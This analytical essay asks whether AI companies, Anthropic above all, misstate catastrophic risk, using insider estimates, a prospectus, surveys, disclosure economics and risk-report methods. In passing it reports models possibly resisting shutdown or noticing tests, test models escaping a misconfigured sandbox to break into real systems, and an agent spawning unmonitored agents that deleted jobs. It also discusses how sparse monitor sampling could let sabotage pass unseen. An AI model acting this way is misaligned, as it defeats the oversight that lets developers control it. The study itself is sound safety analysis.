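Coxon had already denied that this was "a marketing stunt". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. He also accused both companies of downplaying the potential power of what they are building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, developers understate the danger even when they talk about AI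 in general, but this is one former employee's account. Big Technology argues that warnings are terrible marketing for the labs but good for whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances and book deals. But Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

Other insiders and former insiders have given figures of their own:

| Person | Position | Figure | What it covers |
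|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Owner of xAI | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no period given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

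Amodei's figure is the broadest. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, it includes the destabilisation of society and severe misuse as well as existential threats. Irving's and Williams's figures come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which describes Williams's as second-hand.

If a wish to sell shares were inflating these numbers, one would expect the highest to come from executives, but they come from Irving and Williams. The list is too short and haphazard to prove much, though. Nanda's figure comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that interviewed twelve current and former lab employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and included too many members of safety teams. One interviewee, Mary Phuong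 of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June and filed the public version on 26 October. Between those dates, Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reported that a draft had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. In the public version, risks take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

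Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It says models might resist being shut down, and that they may notice when the company is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. It also says AI-assisted research could move too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard its new models.

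Lawyers have an obvious reason to include these warnings. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a material risk that the prospectus left out, but a listed risk that never materialises is unlikely to get anyone sued. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. This gives a company a reason to mention a danger but not to exaggerate its odds, and the warnings quoted in the press include no odds. Many also concern harm to the business. Anthropic warns, for instance, that an accident involving another company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

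The prospectus is slightly better evidence of sincerity than an interview, since officers and directors sign it and can be liable for false statements, but it is also a sales document. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company pairs the warning with a claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company". This is close to what the marketing theory predicts, because the more dangerous AI is, the more valuable a careful developer looks.

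### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks all theories of a corporate plot are clearly false. He first argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The group ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by AI Impacts, which invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of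 respondents gave at least 10%.

The survey is good evidence against the claim that companies invented the worry. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because it provides no separate figure for lab employees, who are probably under-represented. Its question was also broader than the one Hubinger answered, since it had no deadline and counted permanent loss of power as well as extinction. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, which is after Hubinger's decade ends. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over all future time, and thinks such machines will probably arrive after that decade, should give a lower figure for the decade itself. So Hubinger seems considerably more worried than the typical researcher in the survey, though events since 2024 may have narrowed the gap.

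Nine in ten people invited to the AI Impacts survey did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. If none of the nonrespondents would have put the risk at 10% or more, only about 4% of everyone invited would have. That assumption is far too extreme, but a milder version could still lower the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. The AI Impacts survey is officially about progress in AI, so it probably attracted fewer people who were motivated by concern about the risk.

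Other surveys give a mixed picture. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of over 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with high risk estimates, since someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but the experts were rating catastrophes much smaller than extinction. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

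Alexander's second argument is that the leaders of AI companies were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a discussion about the dangers of superintelligence whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking publicly about getting competing organisations to cooperate on safety. This makes it very unlikely that he invented the fear to sell shares. But a sincere belief can still be good for business. Investors and customers may have favoured founders whose honest opinions suited the market, and a company can choose when and how prominently to repeat its views.

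His third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The public reaction supports him. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence that month. But developers could have tried the plan even if it was foolish, and the harm to them has been slow to appear. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61 billion in mid-2025 to an expected $1 trillion or more in October 2026. Rapidly growing revenue explains much of that, but years of alarming statements clearly didn't scare investors away.

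Overall, Alexander is convincing on whether the fear is genuine and less so on whether commercial interests affect how companies express it.

### When rivals discount a warning

If people expect companies to exaggerate, they take true warnings less seriously. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this to competing developers. Each of two labs has a private system for detecting danger, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab. The other lab may suspect it of exaggerating the risk to slow a rival down.

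The first result is that each lab waits for too high a level of risk before acting, because it could lose its place in the race by acting early. Even compelling warnings therefore don't lead to joint action. The second is that a lab can destroy trust in the evidence it shares by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when a rival lab is close to being able to verify it independently.

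A simpler calculation, separate from that model, gives a sense of how much suspicion matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that a lab would always warn about a real danger. If the lab never gives false warnings, hearing one raises the rival's estimate to 100%. If the lab would also warn half the time when there was no danger, the estimate rises only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

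Exaggerating danger is self-defeating if the audience is competitors, which counts against the theory that labs issue warnings to slow each other down. Exaggeration may still work on customers or politicians, who are less able to check the claims. A lab already known for hype gains less from honestly reporting a real danger, even though the drawbacks of reporting it are just as great.

### Loud about the future, quiet about the product

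The arguments for overstatement and understatement are mostly about different claims. Developers have incentives to exaggerate the danger of AI in general or of systems that don't exist yet, and to understate the danger of the model they want to sell now.

| Incentive | What it encourages | Effect on the rating of the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise power | Impressive claims about what AI can do | Small, if safeguards get the credit |
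| Win rules that burden competitors | Warnings about AI in general or freely downloadable models | Small |
| Slow the race | Warnings about systems coming soon | Small |
| Avoid shareholder lawsuits | Long lists of possible harms without odds | Small |
| Release the model and keep selling it | A reassuring risk report | Downward |

Advertising is the most complicated case, because a company may also want to boast about its current model's dangerous abilities. The best commercial position is probably to claim that AI is extremely dangerous, that the company's own model is extremely capable, and that its safeguards make that model safe. A company could therefore overstate the general danger while understating the risk of its own product, so hype in interviews wouldn't show that the risk estimates in its reports are too high.

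The two sets of figures can also both be honest estimates. If Hubinger's 10% is right for the decade and the risk from the whole industry doubles each year, the risk would be about 0.01% in the first year and about 5% in the tenth. A company could reasonably call the first-year risk "very low". If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 1% a year, which would be much harder to describe that way.

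Outsiders can roughly compare what a company's staff forecast with what the company reports. If the staff expect the danger to grow steadily, the ratings of successive models should get worse, as Anthropic's sabotage rating did between February and August. Ratings that stayed flat for years while the staff kept the same forecasts would suggest misreporting. The comparison fails if the staff expect a sudden jump, for example when AI starts to improve itself without human help, because honest ratings could then stay flat until just before the jump. The comparison also works only if the company puts numbers on its ratings.

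## The case against a systematic bias: outside checks and unknowable numbers

A company with a motive to understate its risks may not do so, and if it does, it may not mislead anyone. People who doubt that there is a systematic bias can make two separate arguments. The first is that staff, reviewers and sceptical readers keep companies close to the truth. The second is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not definite enough for a company to understate.

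### Staff, reviewers and reputation

If a company's analysts believe that the risk is 2% and the company publishes 0.9%, the gap stays hidden only if everyone who worked on the figure keeps quiet. AI researchers do speak out, as Hubinger and Coxon showed, but those two were warning mostly about future systems, so their example doesn't tell us how staff would react to a slanted rating of a current model. A whistleblower could easily explain a plain lie to a journalist, but a series of debatable choices that all favour the company would be harder to explain, and the people who made them might see nothing wrong.

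Outside reviewers can catch some of what staff miss or tolerate. A company that knows outsiders will read its internal report has a reason to leave out claims it can't defend. How well this works depends on the access and independence the company allows, and METR reviewed Anthropic's August report on fairly restrictive terms.

A company also needs people to believe its next report, and if it were caught understating its risk estimates, it would struggle to reassure anyone afterwards. But understatement damages a company's reputation only if someone discovers it, and outsiders would find it hard to discover that an estimate of 0.9% should have been 2%.

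### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a firm will voluntarily reveal everything it knows. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, explains the result using managers who want to sell their firms for the highest possible price. The same argument applies to risk.

Suppose the risks from different companies' models are spread evenly between 0 and 10% a year. Each company knows its own figure and can either prove it or say nothing. If they all said nothing, readers would assume the average, 5%. Every company below 5% would then gain by proving its figure. Once they did, silence would imply a risk between 5% and 10%, or 7.5% on average, so companies below 7.5% would prove their figures too. The average for silent companies would then be 8.75%, and this would continue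 until only a company at 10% had nothing to gain.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about his product but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes whatever the salesman hides is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best by hiding nothing.

According to Jiang, the result requires that disclosure has no downside and that everyone knows the firm has the information. Neither condition holds for AI developers. The details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and a written risk analysis can hurt a company in court, so a company may have an innocent reason for leaving something out.

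Readers also can't be sure which tests a company has run. Suppose that half the companies in the example never measured their risk, and readers can't tell which half. Companies with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no results. Of every 100 companies, 50 have no results and an average risk of 5%, and about 21 are hiding results that average 7.9%, so the average risk among silent companies is about 5.9%. Only companies that measured a lower risk than that reveal it. Readers would therefore estimate the risk of a silent company at about 5.9%, even if the company knows it is 9%.

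Even when readers know how many tests there were, they may not have time to study them all. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and finds that the salesman shows him the most favourable pieces. If a company ran 40 tests and a reviewer had time for ten, the company would present its ten best results. A sceptical reviewer would assume that the other 30 went no better than the worst of those ten. That inference is sensible but not very informative.

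Silence can also be the best choice for a firm that doesn't know what its audience wants to hear, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. AI companies have this problem, because an investor may welcome evidence of a dangerous capability that would alarm a regulator.

Real people also tend to be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player had private information and could choose whether to share it with another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read risk reports get almost no feedback about catastrophes.

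These difficulties all concern facts that a company could prove if it wanted to, whereas it can't prove a probability of catastrophe. It can show a reviewer that its model failed to design a virus, but not that this failure makes the annual risk 0.9%. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect companies to disclose test results honestly, and much less reason to expect an honest final risk estimate.

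Even the weaker prediction doesn't fit the published safety frameworks very well. If silence counted against a company, the most cautious developer would have gained by saying exactly how much risk it accepts. But none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored did a good job of this.

### Talk that nobody can check

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a biased expert can't credibly communicate an exact figure this way, but can sometimes credibly say which of several broad ranges it lies in.

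Suppose a risk can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and readers initially think every value equally likely. They want to believe the true figure. The company wants them to believe a figure 0.05 lower, and its loss grows with the square of the gap between their belief and that lower figure. The company and its readers both know all this.

Exact figures can't be credible here. If readers took them at face value, a company with a risk of 0.50 would report 0.45. Readers who expected this would add 0.05 back, so the company would have to report 0.40 to make them believe 0.45, and so on. Broad categories are more stable, because claiming the category below its own would lower readers' beliefs by far more than the 0.05 the company wants.

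When readers hear a category, they believe its midpoint. A company exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between them, so the figure it wants people to believe must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on, this means

(mᵢ − 0.05) − (mᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ)/2 = (mᵢ + mᵢ₊₁)/2 − (mᵢ − 0.05),

which simplifies to

mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ = (mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁) − 0.2.

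Each category is therefore 0.2 narrower than the one below it. If there are three categories and the lowest has width w, then w + (w − 0.2) + (w − 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.533. Four categories would require a lowest width of 0.55 and a highest width of −0.05, which is impossible.

| Message | True risk | What readers believe |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| "Medium" | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
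| "High" | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

A company with a risk of 0.6 would like people to believe 0.55. If it said "low", they would believe 0.267, which is too far below 0.55, so it prefers to say "medium". Dean (2017), whose lecture *Cheap Talk* works through the general case, points out that the names of football teams would work just as well as these words.

Readers' estimates are right on average, since companies that say "low" have an average risk of 26.7%. But readers can't tell a risk of 1% from one of 50%, and any limit a regulator would plausibly set falls inside the "low" category. Using a narrower, more realistic range of risks doesn't help if the bias shrinks in proportion. If everyone agreed that the risk was between 0 and 10%, and the company wanted people to believe a figure half a percentage point too low, "low" would cover everything up to 5.3%.

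The number of usable messages falls quickly as the bias grows:

| Bias, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Most messages possible | "Lowest" category covers risks up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.533 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.700 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 |

These are upper limits. It is always possible that readers ignore the company completely and the company, knowing this, says nothing useful.

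The company loses from this as well. With a bias of 0.05, its average loss is about seven times what it would be if readers always knew the true risk. It would do better, on average, to commit to honest figures before it saw any results, perhaps by giving an outside reviewer full access. This is the best theoretical argument for expecting companies to submit to checks voluntarily. But a company that has already seen a bad result will wish it hadn't made the commitment, and readers have little reason to trust a promise the company can withdraw.

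### Readers who don't adjust

Several of these assumptions are generous to real companies and readers. The company in the model wants people to believe a figure slightly below the truth. If it wanted them to believe the lowest figure possible, they could learn nothing from its statements. The developer in the earlier worked example falls between these cases. It would hold back its AI model if the true risk were above 5%, so a regulator told that the AI model is safe enough to release could conclude only that the risk is below 5%.

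The model also assumes that lying has no downside for the sender. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a downside that grows with the size of the lie. It might come from audits and penalties, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. Kartik's sender wants to look better than it is and almost always exaggerates. Readers expect this and correct for it, so they aren't systematically deceived. If the sender stopped exaggerating, readers would still apply the correction and think it worse than it is.

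If companies want to look safe, this means nearly every figure would be too low, and readers would adjust it upward. The more dangerous companies would give figures that readers could tell apart, while the safest would cluster at the lowest figures. The worse the consequences of lying, the closer the figures would be to the truth. Companies could therefore consistently understate their risks without deceiving anyone.

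Rules don't make such corrections unless somebody writes them in. Suppose every company reports half its true risk and everyone knows it. An investor can double the figure, but a law that forbids release at a reported 1% would allow true risks of up to 2%. Legislators could lower the limit to 0.5%, but they would need to know that companies halve their figures, and the lower limit would block an honest company whose true risk was 0.8%. People still disagree about whether developers overstate or understate their risk, so nobody is likely to know how large the correction should be.

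Some readers don't adjust at all. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) models an audience in which some readers believe whatever they hear. In the model, the sender exaggerates, which biases the resulting decision, but the messages are more precise than they would be if every reader were sophisticated.

Evidence of this comes from the stock market, where analysts are known to recommend shares too favorably. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, compared how large and small investors traded after recommendations. Large investors sold on "hold" and didn't react unusually to "buy". Small investors bought on "buy", did nothing on "hold", and lost money as a result. Large investors were also more suspicious of positive recommendations from analysts whose firms had business ties to the company, while small investors were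 not.

If AI risk reports work the same way, METR and large investors will discount a "very low" rating, but most of the public won't. Legislators could fall into either group. The argument that sophisticated readers will discount such ratings therefore works best for the people who least need protection.

### No method for producing the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more radical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

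Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the result by about 20%. Forecasters have no similar records for AI. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

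A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. The future of AI depends on technical progress and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

The remaining option is personal judgment, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, the median was 0.38%.

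We can't judge whose estimates of rare events to trust by how well they have forecast other questions. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one always reports it and the other never reports anything below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would have the better score, we would need around a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for an entire career without anyone noticing.

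If all this is right, a company that says "0.9%" hasn't understated anything, because there is no correct figure to compare it with. But Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction and about estimates used to justify government restrictions. They don't discuss companies' risk reports, and they say forecasts may be useful to companies. Risk reports also deal with more limited catastrophes, for which there is some direct evidence. For example, an experiment can measure how much a chatbot helps a novice with laboratory work, although, as Anthropic found, the result may not settle how high the risk is.

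Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism also applies to low figures. If no method supports an estimate of 10%, none supports a rating of "very low" either. One reader asked in the comments whether the uncertainty could also mean that the risk is underestimated. Narayanan and Kapoor set that possibility aside because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and those people rely on high estimates. This argument is reasonable for a government considering a ban, but less convincing for a company that uses a low rating to justify releasing a product. The company is imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, so it should have to explain itself too.

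### Finding a slant without the right answer

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that we can sometimes detect a slanted process without knowing what answer an unbiased one would give. Suppose a risk report depends on 20 choices that disinterested experts consider toss-ups. If 15 or more of them lowered the risk estimate, chance alone would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about 2% of the time. In practice the choices wouldn't be fully independent, so the evidence would be weaker.

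Inconsistent standards are another sign, and people can look for them without knowing the true probability of extinction. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both sceptical of extinction estimates, recommend examining the assumptions behind each supposed route to catastrophe. They criticise a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce huge quantities of greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. The question is fair, though RAND may have a good answer, since bomb-grade material is difficult to produce in secret.

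Stock analysts again provide the best real example. In other work, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts with business ties to a company gave more optimistic recommendations than independent analysts but more pessimistic forecasts. Analysts who were sincerely too optimistic should have been optimistic in both. Malmendier and Shanthikumar used this discrepancy to measure hidden incentives without needing to know what the shares were really worth.

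A similar test for an AI company would compare its published rating with the answer the same analysts give to exactly the same question when nothing depends on their answer. Another test would give the analysts similar evidence about their own model and a competitor's, and check whether they treat it the same way.

None of these tests would show how large the understatement was. When the middle half of expert estimates spans a 48-fold range, a company could divide its honest estimate by five and still look reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an outsider could rarely prove that any single figure was too low. An outsider could more realistically show that a company's choices consistently lean one way, but would need to see the options its analysts rejected as well as the ones they chose.

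## Lowering the figure through assumptions and scope

A company can publish a very low risk estimate without using a single number that its analysts couldn't defend. Take one route to catastrophe, in which people use a company's model to help them make a biological weapon. A simple estimate of the yearly risk multiplies three inputs:

annual risk ≈ attempts per year × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the attempt then succeeds.

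Multiplying ten attempts by 0.2 and 0.01 gives a risk of 2%, while five attempts, 0.1 and 0.004 give 0.2%. The product is strictly the expected number of successes, but at rates this low it is almost the same as the risk. Nobody has good data on any of the inputs, so a careful team could settle on either set.

Decisions about scope can change the figure further. Suppose there are two more routes, such as a chemical attack and an attack on the power grid, and each also carries a 2% risk. Counting all three routes gives a total of about 6%. The company could instead count only the first route, and only the fifth of that risk that competitors' models wouldn't create anyway, which gives 0.4%. The table shows how each choice lowers the figure from 6% to 0.4%.

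| Choice | Calculation | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes, higher inputs | 3 × 2% | about 6% |
| Count one route | 10 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 2% |
| Assume five attempts | 5 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 1% |
| Assume that safeguards fail half as often | 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Assume a lower chance of success | 5 × 0.1 × 0.004 | 0.2% |
| Leave out what competitors' models would supply | 0.2% × 1/5 | 0.04% |

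The last figure is 150 times lower than the first, with a factor of 10 coming from the assumptions and 15 from the scope. Readers can correct for the scope if the company discloses it. If they know that 0.04% covers a fifth of one of three routes, they can multiply by 15 to get 0.6%. To correct the assumptions, they would need to see the inputs and have better values for them.

A disinterested panel with the same evidence might also answer 0.04% if asked the same narrow question. The figure would then be honest, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the whole risk.

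### Capability tests that draw out too little

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on how much the model can help, which companies judge mostly from tests. Scores vary a lot with the tools, instructions and number of tries that testers give the model. Researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance *elicitation*.

On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the choice of testers affected the score far more than the choice of model. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was about 2.4 times Anthropic's, close to the ratio between 0.01 and 0.004 in the example, although the chance of making a weapon wouldn't rise in proportion to a test score.

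When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its original test couldn't support it.

A reported score also depends on how many attempts the developer allows for. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. If 0.15 were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would give a 73% chance of at least one success. Allowing for several attempts makes sense for someone writing malicious software, who can fail repeatedly without consequence, but it makes less sense for a model trying to sabotage its developer in secret, since one failure might expose it.

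Companies have ordinary reasons for weak elicitation. Good elicitation takes skilled staff, and companies usually have to finish testing before a release, whereas users have months to discover what works. But the resulting errors mostly understate a model's abilities, because a tester can miss an ability the model has but can't draw out one it lacks. The main exception is a test whose answers have leaked into the training data. Constantin reports that some evaluations leaked into Anthropic's training data. A leaked knowledge test would make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, while a leaked behaviour test might teach the model to look better behaved than it is.

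Even good tests have to be interpreted. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but could not yet do so. It didn't say what scores would have changed that conclusion, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had interpreted the results generously.

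### Safeguards that people assume are working

Anthropic had no obvious motive for failing to notice that its biological weapons filters were off for contractors, but the oversight made its February estimate too low. Constantin, who quotes the August report, and rud.is agree on the main facts. For eleven months, roughly 50,000 people could use the models without the filters. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

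Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent to find out whether anyone had exploited the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses but nothing clearly concerning. Anthropic also argues that real help with a weapon would take sustained contact over weeks, and most of the conversations were short.

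This is reassuring about what happened, but the February estimate concerned what might happen. Suppose a company believes that its filters fail against one attempt in ten. It then allows a one-in-ten chance that attackers have a way around them that it doesn't know about. The overall chance of failure is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19,

which is almost the higher figure in the example. An unnoticed gap that is only 10% likely would be enough to nearly double the risk.

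Errors about safeguards also last longer when they make the company look safe. Customers complain within days if a filter blocks too much, but nobody complains if it is off, and in this case the logging was off too. Even a company with no wish to understate anything would therefore tend to have more undiscovered errors that understate risk than ones that overstate it.

Estimates of the risk from misaligned models depend on monitoring in a similar way. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sums up one of Anthropic's arguments from the August edition: to succeed even once, a model would have to think about the harmful plan a lot, and so would get caught at least once. How convincing that is depends on how much of the model's writing the monitors read, and whether they recognise the plan when they read it. If they read a random quarter of the writing, and ten passages reveal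 the plan, they have a 94% chance of reading at least one of those passages. If they read 0.2%, the chance is 2%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 346 passages reveal the plan.

According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring covers a quarter of the potentially impactful actions from its most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its August rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. In a separate case, an employee's AI agent started other agents that no monitor covered. One of them deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared.

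Three more incidents came to light in July. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that models in a cybersecurity test reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and broke into real computer systems. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that the first incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

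Reading everything would be expensive, so sampling is normal. Because Anthropic published its sampling rates, an outsider can do the calculation above. If a company wrote only "we monitor our models," readers might assume that it reads everything.

### Which dangers count

In its February report, Anthropic rated four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. It chose sabotage because the potential harm is among the largest it worries about and is at least plausible once models match human researchers. Any assessment has to leave out some threats, and a long list of minor ones could obscure the important ones.

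But the company also wrote that the risks were low for each priority threat and that "with this in mind" its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. Such a test has to include harms beyond the priority threats. The risks from each threat also add up. If each of four independent threats had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 4%.

The most conspicuous omission is cyberattacks. They have no chapter, rating or threshold of their own in the August report, although rud.is thinks they did more than anything else to change it. thezvi finds the omission odd but accepts there is an argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself. Leaving cyberattacks out is ordinary scoping if the report is about the very worst outcomes, but it lowers the total if some cyberattacks could be that bad.

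Anthropic designed its current security to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies from stealing its models, but not skilled insiders or the most sophisticated state hackers. It argues that no leading developer can stop those attackers yet, which is a fair account of the industry but doesn't reduce the danger. Someone who stole a model could run it without the company's filters, so the chance of getting past them would be 1 instead of 0.2. Each attempt would then add as much risk as five attempts by ordinary users.

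Anthropic also changed how it treats accidents. In February its description of sabotage included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, thezvi notes, it excluded honest mistakes and careless code. There is a reasonable case for this, since a model that pursues bad goals and a model that makes errors need different remedies. However, Anthropic didn't cover accidents in another chapter. thezvi objects, partly crediting the AI researcher Nate Soares, that an AI might carelessly train a new model or start other agents, which could then behave badly. He thinks that most of the harm in OpenAI's summer incidents was incidental.

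Anthropic's rating for this category rose between the two editions, so the company can't have used the narrower definition to show an improvement. But comparing the two ratings will understate how fast the danger is growing, because the second rating covers less.

### Cut-off dates and competitors

A risk report needs a cutoff date for evidence so that its authors can finish it and reviewers have a fixed text to review. Anthropic (2025) based its first sabotage report largely on evidence up to 20 August, and Bowman and colleagues published it on 28 October, 69 days later. The August 2026 edition covered the period up to 15 July and came out 30 days later.

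When models are improving, any delay in publishing an estimate makes it too low by the time people read it. The effect is usually small. If risk doubles every year, it grows by 14% in 69 days and 6% in 30. If it doubles every three months, it grows by about 70% in 69 days, which is still far less than a factor of 150.

The delay matters more when a company introduces a much stronger model in the meantime. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. By then Anthropic's best model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

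Anthropic could have cited its August cut-off as a reason to ignore incidents that it and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed after 15 July. Instead, it raised the misalignment rating partly because of them.

Comparing a model with its competitors can lower a figure far more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company looks beyond its own models because, if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Marginal risk is therefore the right estimate for a company deciding whether to withdraw a model.

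Marginal risk is the wrong measure of how much danger the public faces, because it can fall while that danger grows. If competitors in the example improved enough to supply 95% of the help instead of 80%, the company could report 0.01% instead of 0.04%, even though its safeguards would be no better and attackers would have more good models to choose from.

Anthropic commits to reporting both marginal and absolute risk, and in February it said that its "very low" rating for automated research applied to both. In Anthropic's case, this largely answers the worry that a company might publish only the marginal figure because that figure suits it.

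### Thresholds that change between editions

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and, Constantin reports, rewrote two of its thresholds in that time. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August position is that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that they didn't meet the old one.

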